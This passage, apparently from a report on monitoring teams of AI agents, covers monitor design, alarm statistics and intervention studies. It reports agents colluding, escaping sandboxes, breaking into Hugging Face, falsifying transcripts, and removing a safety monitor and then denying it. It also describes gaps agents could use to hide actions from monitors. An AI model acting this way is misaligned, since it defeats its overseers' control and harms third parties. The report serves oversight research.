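|---|---|---|---|
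| Start | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After one round | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| After two rounds | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

After two rounds, the email agent looks more suspicious because it depends on a doubtful figure, even though its own work hasn't changed. A monitor could then hold the emails while the owner checks the stock. A real graph neural network replaces the single score with a long list of numbers and learns from examples how much weight to give each message.

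The graph can also show when several agents agree only because they all read the same message. A monitor that judges each agent separately might count that agreement as independent confirmation.

But the pattern of messages isn't enough. On the day of the kettle order, the same agents wrote to each other in the same sequence as on any other day, so the model would also need the content of the messages. The model would miss anything sent through a channel that the trace doesn't cover. An orchestrator that keeps creating new agents changes the graph, which could cause the same trouble that a new tool caused for LumiMAS.

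The experiments with LumiMAS and AgentForesight can't show whether the graph helps. AgentForesight's mathematics and coding teams had only two main roles each, so there was almost no graph to learn from. Solomon and colleagues timed LumiMAS on logs from ten agents, where it took 0.157 seconds, but they didn't measure its accuracy in that test. A fair test would give two monitors the same messages from teams of dozens of agents, but include the senders and recipients for only one monitor.

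### Agents that collude

Collusion is harder to detect because two or more agents coordinate against the interests of the person they work for, and each agent's part may look harmless. AgentForesight's alarms can list only one responsible agent, and Who&When assigns each failure to one agent. AgentRx's nine categories of failure don't include collusion, and neither do the failures in the LumiMAS tests. So high scores on these tests aren't evidence that a monitor would catch collusion.

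A monitor for collusion would have to judge agents jointly. Suppose the shop adds one agent to propose refunds and another to review them, and the owner rates both on how quickly they close complaints. Both would score better if the reviewer approved everything. If 10% of proposed refunds are doubtful and reviewers normally approve 5% of those, about 0.5% of all proposals should be both doubtful and approved. A figure of 8% for this pair would be 16 times the expected rate, even though each refund on its own might look like an ordinary error of judgement.

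That would justify an investigation, but it wouldn't prove collusion. Two agents that run on the same language model may share a blind spot, so the review agent might approve bad refunds because it makes the same mistake as the refund agent. The owner could test this by replaying the same proposals to a copy of the review agent that has never exchanged messages with the refund agent. If the copy approves just as many doubtful refunds, the more likely cause is a shared blind spot or the way the owner rates the agents. If it rejects most of them, the owner should look closely at the messages between the original two agents.

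## What have AI developers' own monitors caught and missed?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing worked together against the company's wishes and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's monitoring software raised two alerts in the two weeks before the break-in and a third six days after it ended. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records no alerts during the break-in. The company has since greatly expanded its monitoring and believes its newer system would have paged staff in time.

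### Three weeks of alerts

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many agents looked for ways to cheat, and they built an unplanned message board to help each other. An internal team had already seen an agent use such a board and reach the internet without permission around 26 May.

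| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal software service under heavy agent traffic | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials |
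| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed, using a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet and started a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident affected its data |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests |
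| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI informed Hugging Face, blocked the test and cut network access |

On 27 June the monitoring worked, but the decision that followed was wrong. The tool raised an alert within about a day of the agents taking control of the internal service, and the responders correctly identified where the activity came from. OpenAI's report gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue. One plausible reason is that a test of hacking ability produces suspicious traffic by design, so staff can easily mistake a real warning for part of the test.

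On 5 July the responders blocked the weaknesses they had found, but the tests resumed two days later with agents just as inclined to look for new ones. The leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or why it mattered, although responders had found it eight days earlier. The shop's agents similarly failed to pass on the word "cases".

How much of the delay came from detection depends on when the damage window starts. If it starts at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, when agents regained internet access, detection took eleven and a half days, until the next alert at 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, so detection took up 98% of the window. If the window starts on 26 June, when agents first took control of the internal service, detection took about a day, and OpenAI needed another 22 days to stop the tests for good.

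In the last five and a half hours, agents gained access to 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI believed it had stopped all work with the main model's family by 23 July, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

The test results also suggest that a monitor should have concentrated on runs where the task had never been solved or the agent had more time to reason. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the discussion. An operator could identify both kinds of run without having to guess what the agents might do.

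### What outside investigators could establish

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. It is by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files there by the end of 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

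That is more than 500 posts an hour. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 194 hours, or almost five working weeks, to read them all. Within a few hours of the first post, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages, so people reading the board would have fallen behind on the first evening.

One agent acted somewhat like an orchestrator, although nobody had appointed it. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. A monitor that used the graph of messages could probably have identified this agent, but isolating it would have left the other 90% of assignments in place.

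The investigation was short and narrow. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which excludes the June alert and the response to it. They had about 1,300 transcripts and the messages, but both were missing some communication. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The researchers acknowledge considering that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's planned fixes or the claims in its own report.

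They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and describe those agents as often unreliable. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the team's limit rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of a word). The analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. The counts of agents and messages are probably accurate to within rounding, but the claims about what agents were trying to do depend partly on models judging other models. A live monitor has the same difficulty, with much less time for analysis.

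### Reading an agent's reasoning

OpenAI's main response was to extend chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second model reads an agent's written reasoning along with its tool calls. The reasoning helps because an agent can take the same action for different purposes. If the shop's email agent opens the whole customer list, it may be looking for one address or preparing to copy the list, and its reasoning will often show which.

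Wijk and colleagues found from the agents' reasoning during the incident that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI found that the models' reasoning was "highly explicit" about trying to deceive the software that graded them. A monitor that read this reasoning would not have had to infer the agents' aims from network traffic.

An agent's reasoning is less useful to a monitor for catching honest mistakes. The stock agent might have written "the database shows 5, so there are five kettles". That sounds sensible, and a monitor would still need to know that the warehouse counts in cases to catch the mistake.

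OpenAI was already monitoring some of its agents before the incident. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system from March that used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the tool calls and reasoning of the company's coding agents. It reviewed sessions after they had ended and sent suspicious ones to people. The system could read the relevant evidence, but OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring concentrated on coding agents rather than research work, and ExploitGym was research work.

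The record that a monitor reads may also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them. But OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors use. Both can be true if the monitors use a separate record that agents can't alter.

### Pausing a run because of its direction

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a newer monitor that reads an agent's whole trajectory as it develops, so it can interrupt a session, unlike a monitor that reviews finished ones. If the agent seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

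OpenAI built it after trouble with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model was once told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and then published the results on a public website. OpenAI quickly took the submission down, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

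To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the post doesn't report the number of cases, the recall or the false-alarm rate. The model also didn't necessarily repeat its earlier actions, so a replay could contain different misbehavior from the original.

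The label "low severity" may also understate how dangerous the missed cases were. In one, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out before it ran. If OpenAI rated these cases by the harm they did, luck made the monitor look better. Potential harm matters more to an operator who wants to know what the monitor will miss next time.

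OpenAI published these results on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. In the post, OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of safeguards since the long-running model returned to limited use. The monitor covered that limited use, while the break-in came from a separate set of tests, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. But they do show that a clean record in one part of a company is weak evidence about the rest.

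### Layers of monitors

By the end of October OpenAI was running several monitors in sequence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by people:

| Layer | Monitor | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | Small classifiers read the model's internal activity, which costs far less than having another large model read its text |
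| 1 | Model-based reviewer | A language model judges what the agent wrote and did |
| 2 | Investigative agent | An agent can look for further evidence instead of judging one piece of text |
| 3 | Automated investigation | Software can examine a suspicious case more deeply before it takes up anyone's time |
| – | Human response | People decide what to do |

Such a sequence keeps most harmless runs from reaching the expensive layers. Suppose an operator has 100,000 harmless runs and 20 bad ones, and each layer passes on only what it flags. The following rates are invented, and the example is shortened to three automated layers.

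| Layer | Recall | False-alarm rate | Bad runs passed on | Harmless runs passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 90% | 2% | 18 | 2,000 |
| Reviewer | 90% | 5% | 16 | 100 |
| Investigator | 95% | 10% | 15 | 10 |

People would receive about 25 cases, 15 of them real, which is far better than the shop's 63 alarms a day, 49 of them false. But the whole sequence would catch only 77% of bad runs (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95), a lower share than any single layer, because a bad run that the probe misses never reaches the better monitors.

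The operator could therefore set the probe to flag more runs. If its recall rose to 99% and its false-alarm rate to 10%, the sequence would catch about 17 bad runs instead of 15. However, the reviewer would have to read five times as many harmless runs, and people would receive 50 false alarms instead of 10. The operator could also estimate what the probe misses, with little extra work, by sending a random sample of unflagged runs to the later layers.

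OpenAI estimated that its monitoring adds 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026), in August that work included training and tests with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of the then-unreleased Astra. OpenAI did not reveal what share of its total computing this work used. If it was half of the computing used to run models, the overhead on that total would be 10%.

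The system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false before they must pause the activity. If both periods run out, an agent could run for an hour between detection and the decision to pause it. In that time, the fifty agents from the earlier example would make 12,000 tool calls. An hour is much better than eleven days, but it is still a long time for agents that can publish or delete things. Staff now also have Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads that appears on OpenAI's *Safety* page for November.

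### How much does the monitor read?

A monitor's recall usually describes how well it does on the runs it reads, so the runs it never reads have to count against it separately:

share of bad actions caught = coverage × recall on what the monitor reads

Two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's earlier monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They could read OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They estimated how much agent activity the system monitored and investigated whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it.

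*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports the researchers' estimate that the monitor covered between 75% and 94% of the activity of agents running on the company's most capable models. It covered 99.2% of the work of internal Codex agents, but a gap in the system left about 10% of that work unread from May to July. The monitor therefore read about 89% of Codex activity in those months (0.992 × 0.9). If it caught 90% of the bad actions it read, it would have caught about 80% of all bad actions. At 75% coverage, the same monitor would catch about 68%.

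The formula assumes that bad actions are spread evenly over monitored and unmonitored work. The Hugging Face incident is a counterexample, because it began in research tests that OpenAI monitored less than coding. Agents could also seek out gaps in monitoring. The researchers found that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitor or postponed their own review indefinitely, though the researchers could not check whether any agent had postponed its review. Some models already show signs of avoiding monitors, and Constantin mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

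OpenAI's staff had found the gap in Codex coverage before the researchers from METR and Redwood arrived, and fixed it during their visit. OpenAI told the researchers that it had also patched every other flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they have not tested the patches. The coverage figures describe the system on or before 21 July, when monitoring did not yet cover reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), from December, lists monitoring of both training and internal deployment. Coverage has therefore probably improved, but the outside estimates are too old to show by how much.

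OpenAI checks its newer system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current activity and attempts by testers to defeat it. These methods complement each other fairly well. Recorded incidents are realistic but include only failures that somebody noticed. Simulated attacks can cover things that have never happened, but only if a tester thinks of them. Audits of ordinary activity are the best way to find unexpected failures, though serious ones are rare and an auditor may have to read a lot to find one.

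### Would the new monitor have caught the break-in?

In its technical report, OpenAI says it believes the newer system, had it been running at the time, would have caught the early activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

It is plausible that an alert would have come more than a day before confidential data was first disclosed. Hugging Face's systems first disclosed the data at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the alert would have had to arrive before 04:38 on 10 July. By then the agents had had internet access for more than two days and a new message board for a day and a half, and their reasoning was explicit. A monitor active in May might even have caught the first message board, about eight weeks earlier.

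But OpenAI made this judgement about its own system, after it knew what the agents had done. The company acknowledges that hindsight helped it recognise this type of behaviour when it later reviewed old runs. Finding a known incident is easier than finding the next one, which may look quite different. Outside researchers haven't confirmed the claim. Wijk and colleagues left OpenAI's claims out of their investigation, and Rein and Kaufman examined the older system.

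The claim also leaves out false alarms, which matter a lot in a hacking test because even a well-behaved agent's reasoning is full of the attack plans it was assigned to make. If the monitor had read 20,000 harmless runs and paged staff about 1% of them, staff would have received 200 false pages. At half an hour each, these would have taken 100 hours to clear, and the real warning could have arrived on time but waited in the queue.

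A page alone would not have been enough either, since OpenAI's staff had already received a correct alert on 27 June and let the run continue. The new rule about pausing may therefore be more valuable than the new monitor. The June alert was not false, so the rule would have required responders to pause the run if the system had rated the alert as severe enough.

A fair test would freeze the monitor and run it on every ExploitGym run from that week, and on similar tests where nothing went wrong. Somebody outside OpenAI would then count how many times it paged someone before 10 July and how many of those pages were false alarms. Without such a test, it is reasonable to believe that the monitor would have flagged the activity, but not that it would have prevented the break-in.

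### Checking actions before they happen

OpenAI also tried Codex's auto-review, the blocking monitor that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox, on runs from the incident. Auto-review was not active during the ExploitGym tests, but in preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI tried. A blocking monitor has a clear advantage here because it can stop an action without paging staff or waiting for them to decide.

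Catching most violations may not be enough when hundreds of agents share what they find. In the tests by Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. If each of the 700 agents in the attack had made one forbidden attempt, and the reviewer had caught the same share, about 68 attempts would have got through. An agent that succeeded could have posted the result for the others to use. At the same catch rate, a single agent that made ten separate attempts would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.903¹⁰) of getting at least one past the reviewer.

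These calculations are too simple because they assume that every attempt has the same independent chance. Codex halts an agent after repeated denials, so it might never make a tenth attempt. But agents that learn from denials would do better over time, and Constantin reports that Codex agents could in principle have got past both the sandbox and auto-review. A monitor that blocks actions should therefore also count denials across all the agents on related tasks. If seven hundred agents had one denial each, the total would be an obvious reason to pause the test, even though no single agent would stand out.

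The classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar weakness. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's coding study, close to the 9.7% miss rate of Codex's reviewer, but the two tests used different cases, so the results can't be used to judge which product is safer. The commands in Anthropic's test were also plainly dangerous, and an agent trying to avoid the classifier would presumably choose less obvious ones. Still, the human testers did far worse, so going back to asking people about each action would be a poor solution.

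OpenAI's experiments suggest that prevention can help more than either kind of monitor. When the company gave the models Codex's normal harness and instructions, their tendency to compromise systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its earlier level, which would leave fewer bad actions for a monitor to miss. This result is also preliminary, and OpenAI designed the evaluation after the incident, so it may fit that incident unusually well.

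### Will chain-of-thought monitoring keep working?

The more OpenAI depends on agents' written reasoning, the more it matters whether future models keep writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two model abilities that could undermine monitoring that reasoning.

The first ability is solving problems without a chain of thought. If a model can plan a harmful action internally, the monitor has no reasoning to read and must judge only the action. The study found that this ability improves as a model gets better at predicting text, and that some changes to the model's architecture also improve it. The second ability is controlling what the chain of thought contains, which could let a model leave out the incriminating part. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this ability.

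OpenAI calls these imperfect measures of how well a monitor can read a model. A model that can hide its reasoning won't necessarily do so, and the agents in the July incident wrote openly about their plans. Still, the company concludes that its models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. The trend is awkward because better text prediction is one of developers' main goals.

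Activation probes are a partial alternative because they don't depend on what the model writes. But they must be trained to recognize internal activity that indicates a problem, and a probe trained on older models may not work on one with a different architecture. Tool calls are the most durable evidence if the harness records them all, because an agent can't change anything outside itself without them.

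Developers will therefore have to keep remeasuring their monitors, and outsiders will need access if anyone else is to trust the results. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitoring, including that the monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect agents running without authorisation, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The last claim matters because developers often build monitors from their own models. A monitor that shares the agents' blind spots could approve bad actions for the same reasons the agents took them, as the shop's refund reviewer might.

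## When should an alarm trigger action, and does acting help?

In the earlier shop example, 49 of 63 daily alarms were false. The share of false alarms is much higher when harmful actions are rarer. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, 10 of which are harmful, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It would flag 9 of the harmful actions and about 1,000 of the harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be real.

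Better recall hardly changes this, because catching the tenth harmful action adds only one real alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found the same problem in monitors that detect failed runs. They recommend using these monitors to rank runs for review, not to replace review.

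A monitor like this can still be useful if each alarm triggers only a minor interruption. With about 111 false alarms for every real one, an automatic response is worthwhile when the harm it prevents is more than 111 times the harm done by a needless interruption. Holding an email for a few seconds while a stronger model reads it could easily meet that threshold. Halting all of the shop's agents probably wouldn't. In ProbGuard's household tests, too, re-prompting the agent preserved far more completed tasks than halting it.

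The company could also gather more evidence before it acts, by passing each alarm to a second monitor, as OpenAI's layered system does, or by looking at the rest of the run.

### Adding up evidence step by step

A monitor that tests a run after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each test had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a healthy run of 100 steps would trigger at least one 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). A statistical method called testing by betting limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

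The monitor starts with £1 of imaginary money and bets at each step that the run is unhealthy. The bets have to be fair, meaning that the money doesn't grow on average if the run is healthy. Suppose 10% of steps look suspicious in a healthy run and 40% do in a failing one. A suspicious step then multiplies the money by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and an ordinary step multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. The average multiplier in a healthy run is:

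0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1

The alarm goes off when the money reaches 1/α, where α is the largest chance of a false alarm per run that the operator will accept. If α is 0.05, the threshold is £20.

| Step | How it looks | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspicious | 4 | £4.00 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 2/3 | £2.67 |
| 3 | Suspicious | 4 | £10.67 |
| 4 | Suspicious | 4 | £42.67, so the alarm goes off |

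At most 5% of healthy runs can ever reach £20, however long they last. If more than 5% did, a monitor that stopped betting at £20 would finish with more than 0.05 × £20 = £1 on average, which fair bets can't produce from a £1 start.

The drawback is delay, because at these rates a failing run typically takes about ten steps to reach the threshold, and the agents keep working in the meantime. The kettle run might never have reached it, because nearly all of its 60 steps looked ordinary.

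### Where the guarantee breaks down

The 5% limit depends on a correct model of healthy runs. If 25% of steps in healthy runs actually looked suspicious, the money would tend to grow, and nearly every healthy run would set off the alarm if it lasted long enough.

Interacting agents make such errors likely. The chance of a suspicious step in a healthy run must stay at 10% or less whatever has happened so far, though the steps don't have to be independent. Suppose the mail server stops responding and three email agents each report a failed call. A monitor that multiplies their evidence, a factor of 4 from each agent, gets 4³ = 64 and raises an alarm, although there was only one fault, which no agent caused. Averaging the evidence would give 4, but it would dilute a strong signal from a single bad agent.

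α applies to each run separately, so false alarms add up across many runs. With 1,000 healthy runs a day and α at 0.05, the owner could expect up to 50 false alarms a day. To expect no more than one, the owner would have to lower α to 0.001, which raises the threshold to £1,000. A failing run would then need about 22 steps to reach the threshold instead of ten.

### Learning what to bet on

In the example, somebody had already decided which steps look suspicious. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes a system that learns this from past runs. The system starts with 5,356 yes-or-no facts about a run, such as whether a tool call has just failed or the agent has repeated an action. It searches for combinations of these facts that hold at many steps of failed runs and fewer steps of successful ones, and produces a short set of rules that a person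 can read.

The paper tested the method on a coding agent that used Ministral 3 8B, a small model, to fix 300 bugs in real software. The system learned seven rules from 180 of the runs. In about 90% of the successful training runs, a rule held at no more than 68% of steps. In about 40% of the failed runs, a rule held at 88% of steps or more. Because 68% and 88% are fairly close, each step is weak evidence. By the paper's formula, a step where a rule holds multiplies the alarm score by about 1.07, and any other step multiplies it by 0.77. With α at 0.01 and a threshold of 100, even a run where a rule held at every step would need 73 steps to trigger the alarm. That delay is acceptable for abandoning hopeless work but far too long for preventing a harmful action.

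On the other 120 runs, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. This saved 34.46% of the tokens. The success rate was 21.6% among the runs that continued, compared with 18.3% among all 120 without the monitor, but the agent solved 19 tasks instead of 22.

The false-alarm rate was therefore 13.6%, although α was 1%. The two figures are consistent because α covers only the betting. The full guarantee also allows for a share of unusual successful runs, which Chen and colleagues set at 10%, and for how much the rules change when the training runs change. It depends on future runs resembling past ones. The test included only 22 successful runs, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%.

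The experiment involved one agent at a time. For settings with several agents, Chen and colleagues point to work by Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, who use betting to detect agents that strategically depart from expected behaviour.

### An accurate alarm can still make things worse

Losing three solved tasks to save a third of the tokens may be a good trade if the operator can use those tokens to solve more than three others. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, give a formula for the case where each alarm triggers a fresh start. Let q be the chance that the run would succeed if left alone, and p the chance that a new attempt would succeed with the remaining budget. Then:

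change in success rate = (1 − q) × recall × p − q × false-alarm rate × (1 − p)

The first term counts failing runs that the restart rescues, and the second counts good runs that it ruins. Suppose a monitor has 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and half of all runs would succeed if left alone. Restarting whenever it raises an alarm lowers the success rate by 5 points if new attempts never succeed, but raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time. The formula assumes that a restart restores the starting state, but in the shop it wouldn't once the emails had gone out.

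Jain and Vedam also used recorded attempts at 19 programming tasks to estimate the effect of restarting after 16 of 30 model calls. For GPT-5.6 Luna, success on the first seven tasks rose from 82.9% to 85.1%, but the whole gain came from one failed attempt at one task, and it disappeared when they added the other 12 tasks. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same rule lowered success by 42.3 percentage points, because many of its solutions came after the sixteenth call. The rule depended only on the number of calls, so these results don't test a learned monitor.

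In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor whose predictions of failure triggered an intervention. Given one failing and one successful case, the monitor would rate the failing one riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent that it would probably fail. The table gives success rates without the monitor and with the best of four versions of the intervention.

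| Tasks | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Intervention helped only on the household tasks, where agents nearly always failed anyway. Vasudev and colleagues explain this with two rates: r, the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d, the share of successful runs that it ruins. Intervention helps when:

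failure rate > d / (r + d)

In a trial on 50 household tasks, intervention rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and ruined about 56% of the runs that would have succeeded (d). At those rates, intervention helps overall only if the agent would otherwise fail more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, so intervention helped slightly. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial of this size before switching on automatic intervention, which seems like good advice given how much the three models differed.

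Better prediction would not have helped much. Interrupting at random, as often as the monitor did, gave 49% success on HotPotQA with Qwen, compared with 51% for the monitor. Even perfect knowledge of which runs would fail would have added only 4 to 8 points. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often about to answer correctly. A single undo could make it abandon a right answer and start searching.

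Both interventions were crude, since neither told the agent what was wrong. The monitor was also a very small model, although a version 23 times larger predicted no better. Still, the same arithmetic applies to the shop's earlier monitor, which caught 14 bad runs a day and interrupted 49 good ones. Unless a correction is at least 3.5 times as likely to fix a bad run as to ruin a good one, the owner would be better off ignoring the alarms.

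### Many errors go away without help

Agents often fix their own mistakes, which is one reason not to intervene at every alarm. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied both successful and failed runs of agents that used websites and desktop software. They found 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors (52%), often within a few steps. The recovery rate was 55% in the desktop runs and 33% in the web runs, which also used a different model.

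This favours waiting when an error is reversible, but it is a poor reason to wait before a payment, because an agent that notices its mistake two steps later has already sent the money. Recovery here means only that the agent got past that particular error, and the agent may still have failed the task.

Nobody has a reliable way to choose when to intervene. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) examined alarms based on a running estimate of an agent's frustration. In its five runs, the estimate rose and didn't come back down, so the alarm stayed on. Small language models repeatedly delayed intervention, and frontier models only roughly matched people's timing, even with the full record.

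The content of the correction matters too. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) reports that a second version of an agent's setup rescued 23.4% of failures when the agent could see the problem and had a way to correct it, compared with 9.5% when no failure was visible in the log. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) studies tools that fail without reporting an error. A detector added a notice to the tool's result, and the agent could then switch to a listed substitute. Completed workflows rose from 35 to 90 out of 320, a large improvement, but 230 still failed. Because so few workflows succeeded at the start, the intervention also had few successful runs it could have harmed.

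### Three systems that correct agents

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) intervenes selectively and gives specific advice. Before each action, a language model reads the agent's last five rounds of reasoning, action and result. If the action has an invalid format, the agent must replace it. If the agent is stuck or its reasoning doesn't match what it has observed, Sentry describes the problem and adds up to five lessons from similar past failures. It then monitors the agent over the next ten rounds and stores a new lesson only if the agent recovers.

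The main tests used the small model Qwen3.5-9B for both the agent and Sentry. Ji and colleagues also connected AgentForesight, the learned monitor with the 2.4% false-alarm rate, to the same agent.

| Test | Agent alone | With AgentForesight | With Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, average reward | 0.170 | 0.168 | 0.468 |
| Everyday apps, checks passed | 25.6% | 24.2% | 38.5% |
| Software bugs, share fixed | 20% | 24% | 30% |
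| Websites, share of steps completed | 42.0% | 43.0% | 73.6% |

AgentForesight made almost no difference outside the bug-fixing test. It learned from different kinds of agents, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the result suggests that a monitor's score on recorded runs may not carry over to live ones.

Ji and colleagues got better evidence for Sentry by taking 200 points where it gave advice and continuing each run twice from the same state, once with the advice and once without. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of cases with advice and 33.5% without. The final score was better with advice in 74 cases, the same in 101 and worse in 25 (one in eight), so the advice clearly helped on balance.

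Checking whether the agent needed help before intervening was essential. When Ji and colleagues removed this check, the shopping reward fell to 0.136, below that of the agent alone. The agent also did worse when it was given all the lessons permanently than when it was shown them only when a matching problem arose. The full system used 1.54 times as many tokens as the agent alone.

*AgentTether* starts after a run has failed. It builds a graph of which steps share data or errors, finds the unusual parts, and uses a language model to identify the probable cause. The agent receives this diagnosis before it tries again. During the new attempt, the harness watches for repeated calls, drift from the task, and corrections the agent still hasn't made, and it adds reminders.

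The agent initially failed 123 of the test's 261 customer-service tasks. Each method then got up to three more attempts at those 123.

| What the agent received | Tasks repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, just another attempt | 53 (43%) |
| The evaluator's verdict on the failed run | 48 (39%) |
| Its own reflection on the failure | 55 (45%) |
| AgentTether's diagnosis | 74 (60%) |
| The diagnosis, plus reminders during the attempt | 85 (69%) |

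The first row is a useful yardstick for every study of this kind, because simply trying again repaired 43% of the failures.

Reminders helped because agents drifted away from the diagnosis. After 5 tool calls, 71% of the new attempts were still following it, and after 13 calls fewer than half were. On the banking tasks, which were the longest, adding reminders fixed 13 that the diagnosis alone had not, but 3 that the diagnosis alone had fixed now failed. Those 3 averaged 29 interventions each, compared with 11 for the 13 that reminders fixed. Repeated warnings around a necessary action seem to have made the agent replan instead of carrying it out. On the airline tasks, reminders fixed 2 and caused 2 to fail.

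Every task in the test had already failed, so AgentTether could not make a successful first attempt worse. An operator would need some other way to know that a run had failed, and a way to reset everything before the next attempt. Banks usually can't reset a real account the way a test environment resets a simulated one.

Both of these experiments used single agents. *ResonAct* (Chintada, Gantyat et al., 2026) tested two teams, one with an orchestrator and nine workers using everyday apps, and the other with about ten agents processing sales orders. The system continuously tracks measures such as how often the orchestrator calls the same worker again and how often each tool fails. If a measure stays abnormal for several checks in a row, a language model diagnoses the problem. The harness then adds guidance to an agent's prompt before its next turn, and may allow a retry.

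| Team and model | Healthy runs flagged | Completed without ResonAct | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps, Granite-8B | 73.0% | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| Apps, Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 11.3% | 16.1% |
| Sales, Granite-8B | 53.8% | 80.8% | 88.0% |
| Sales, Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 73.7% | 83.7% |

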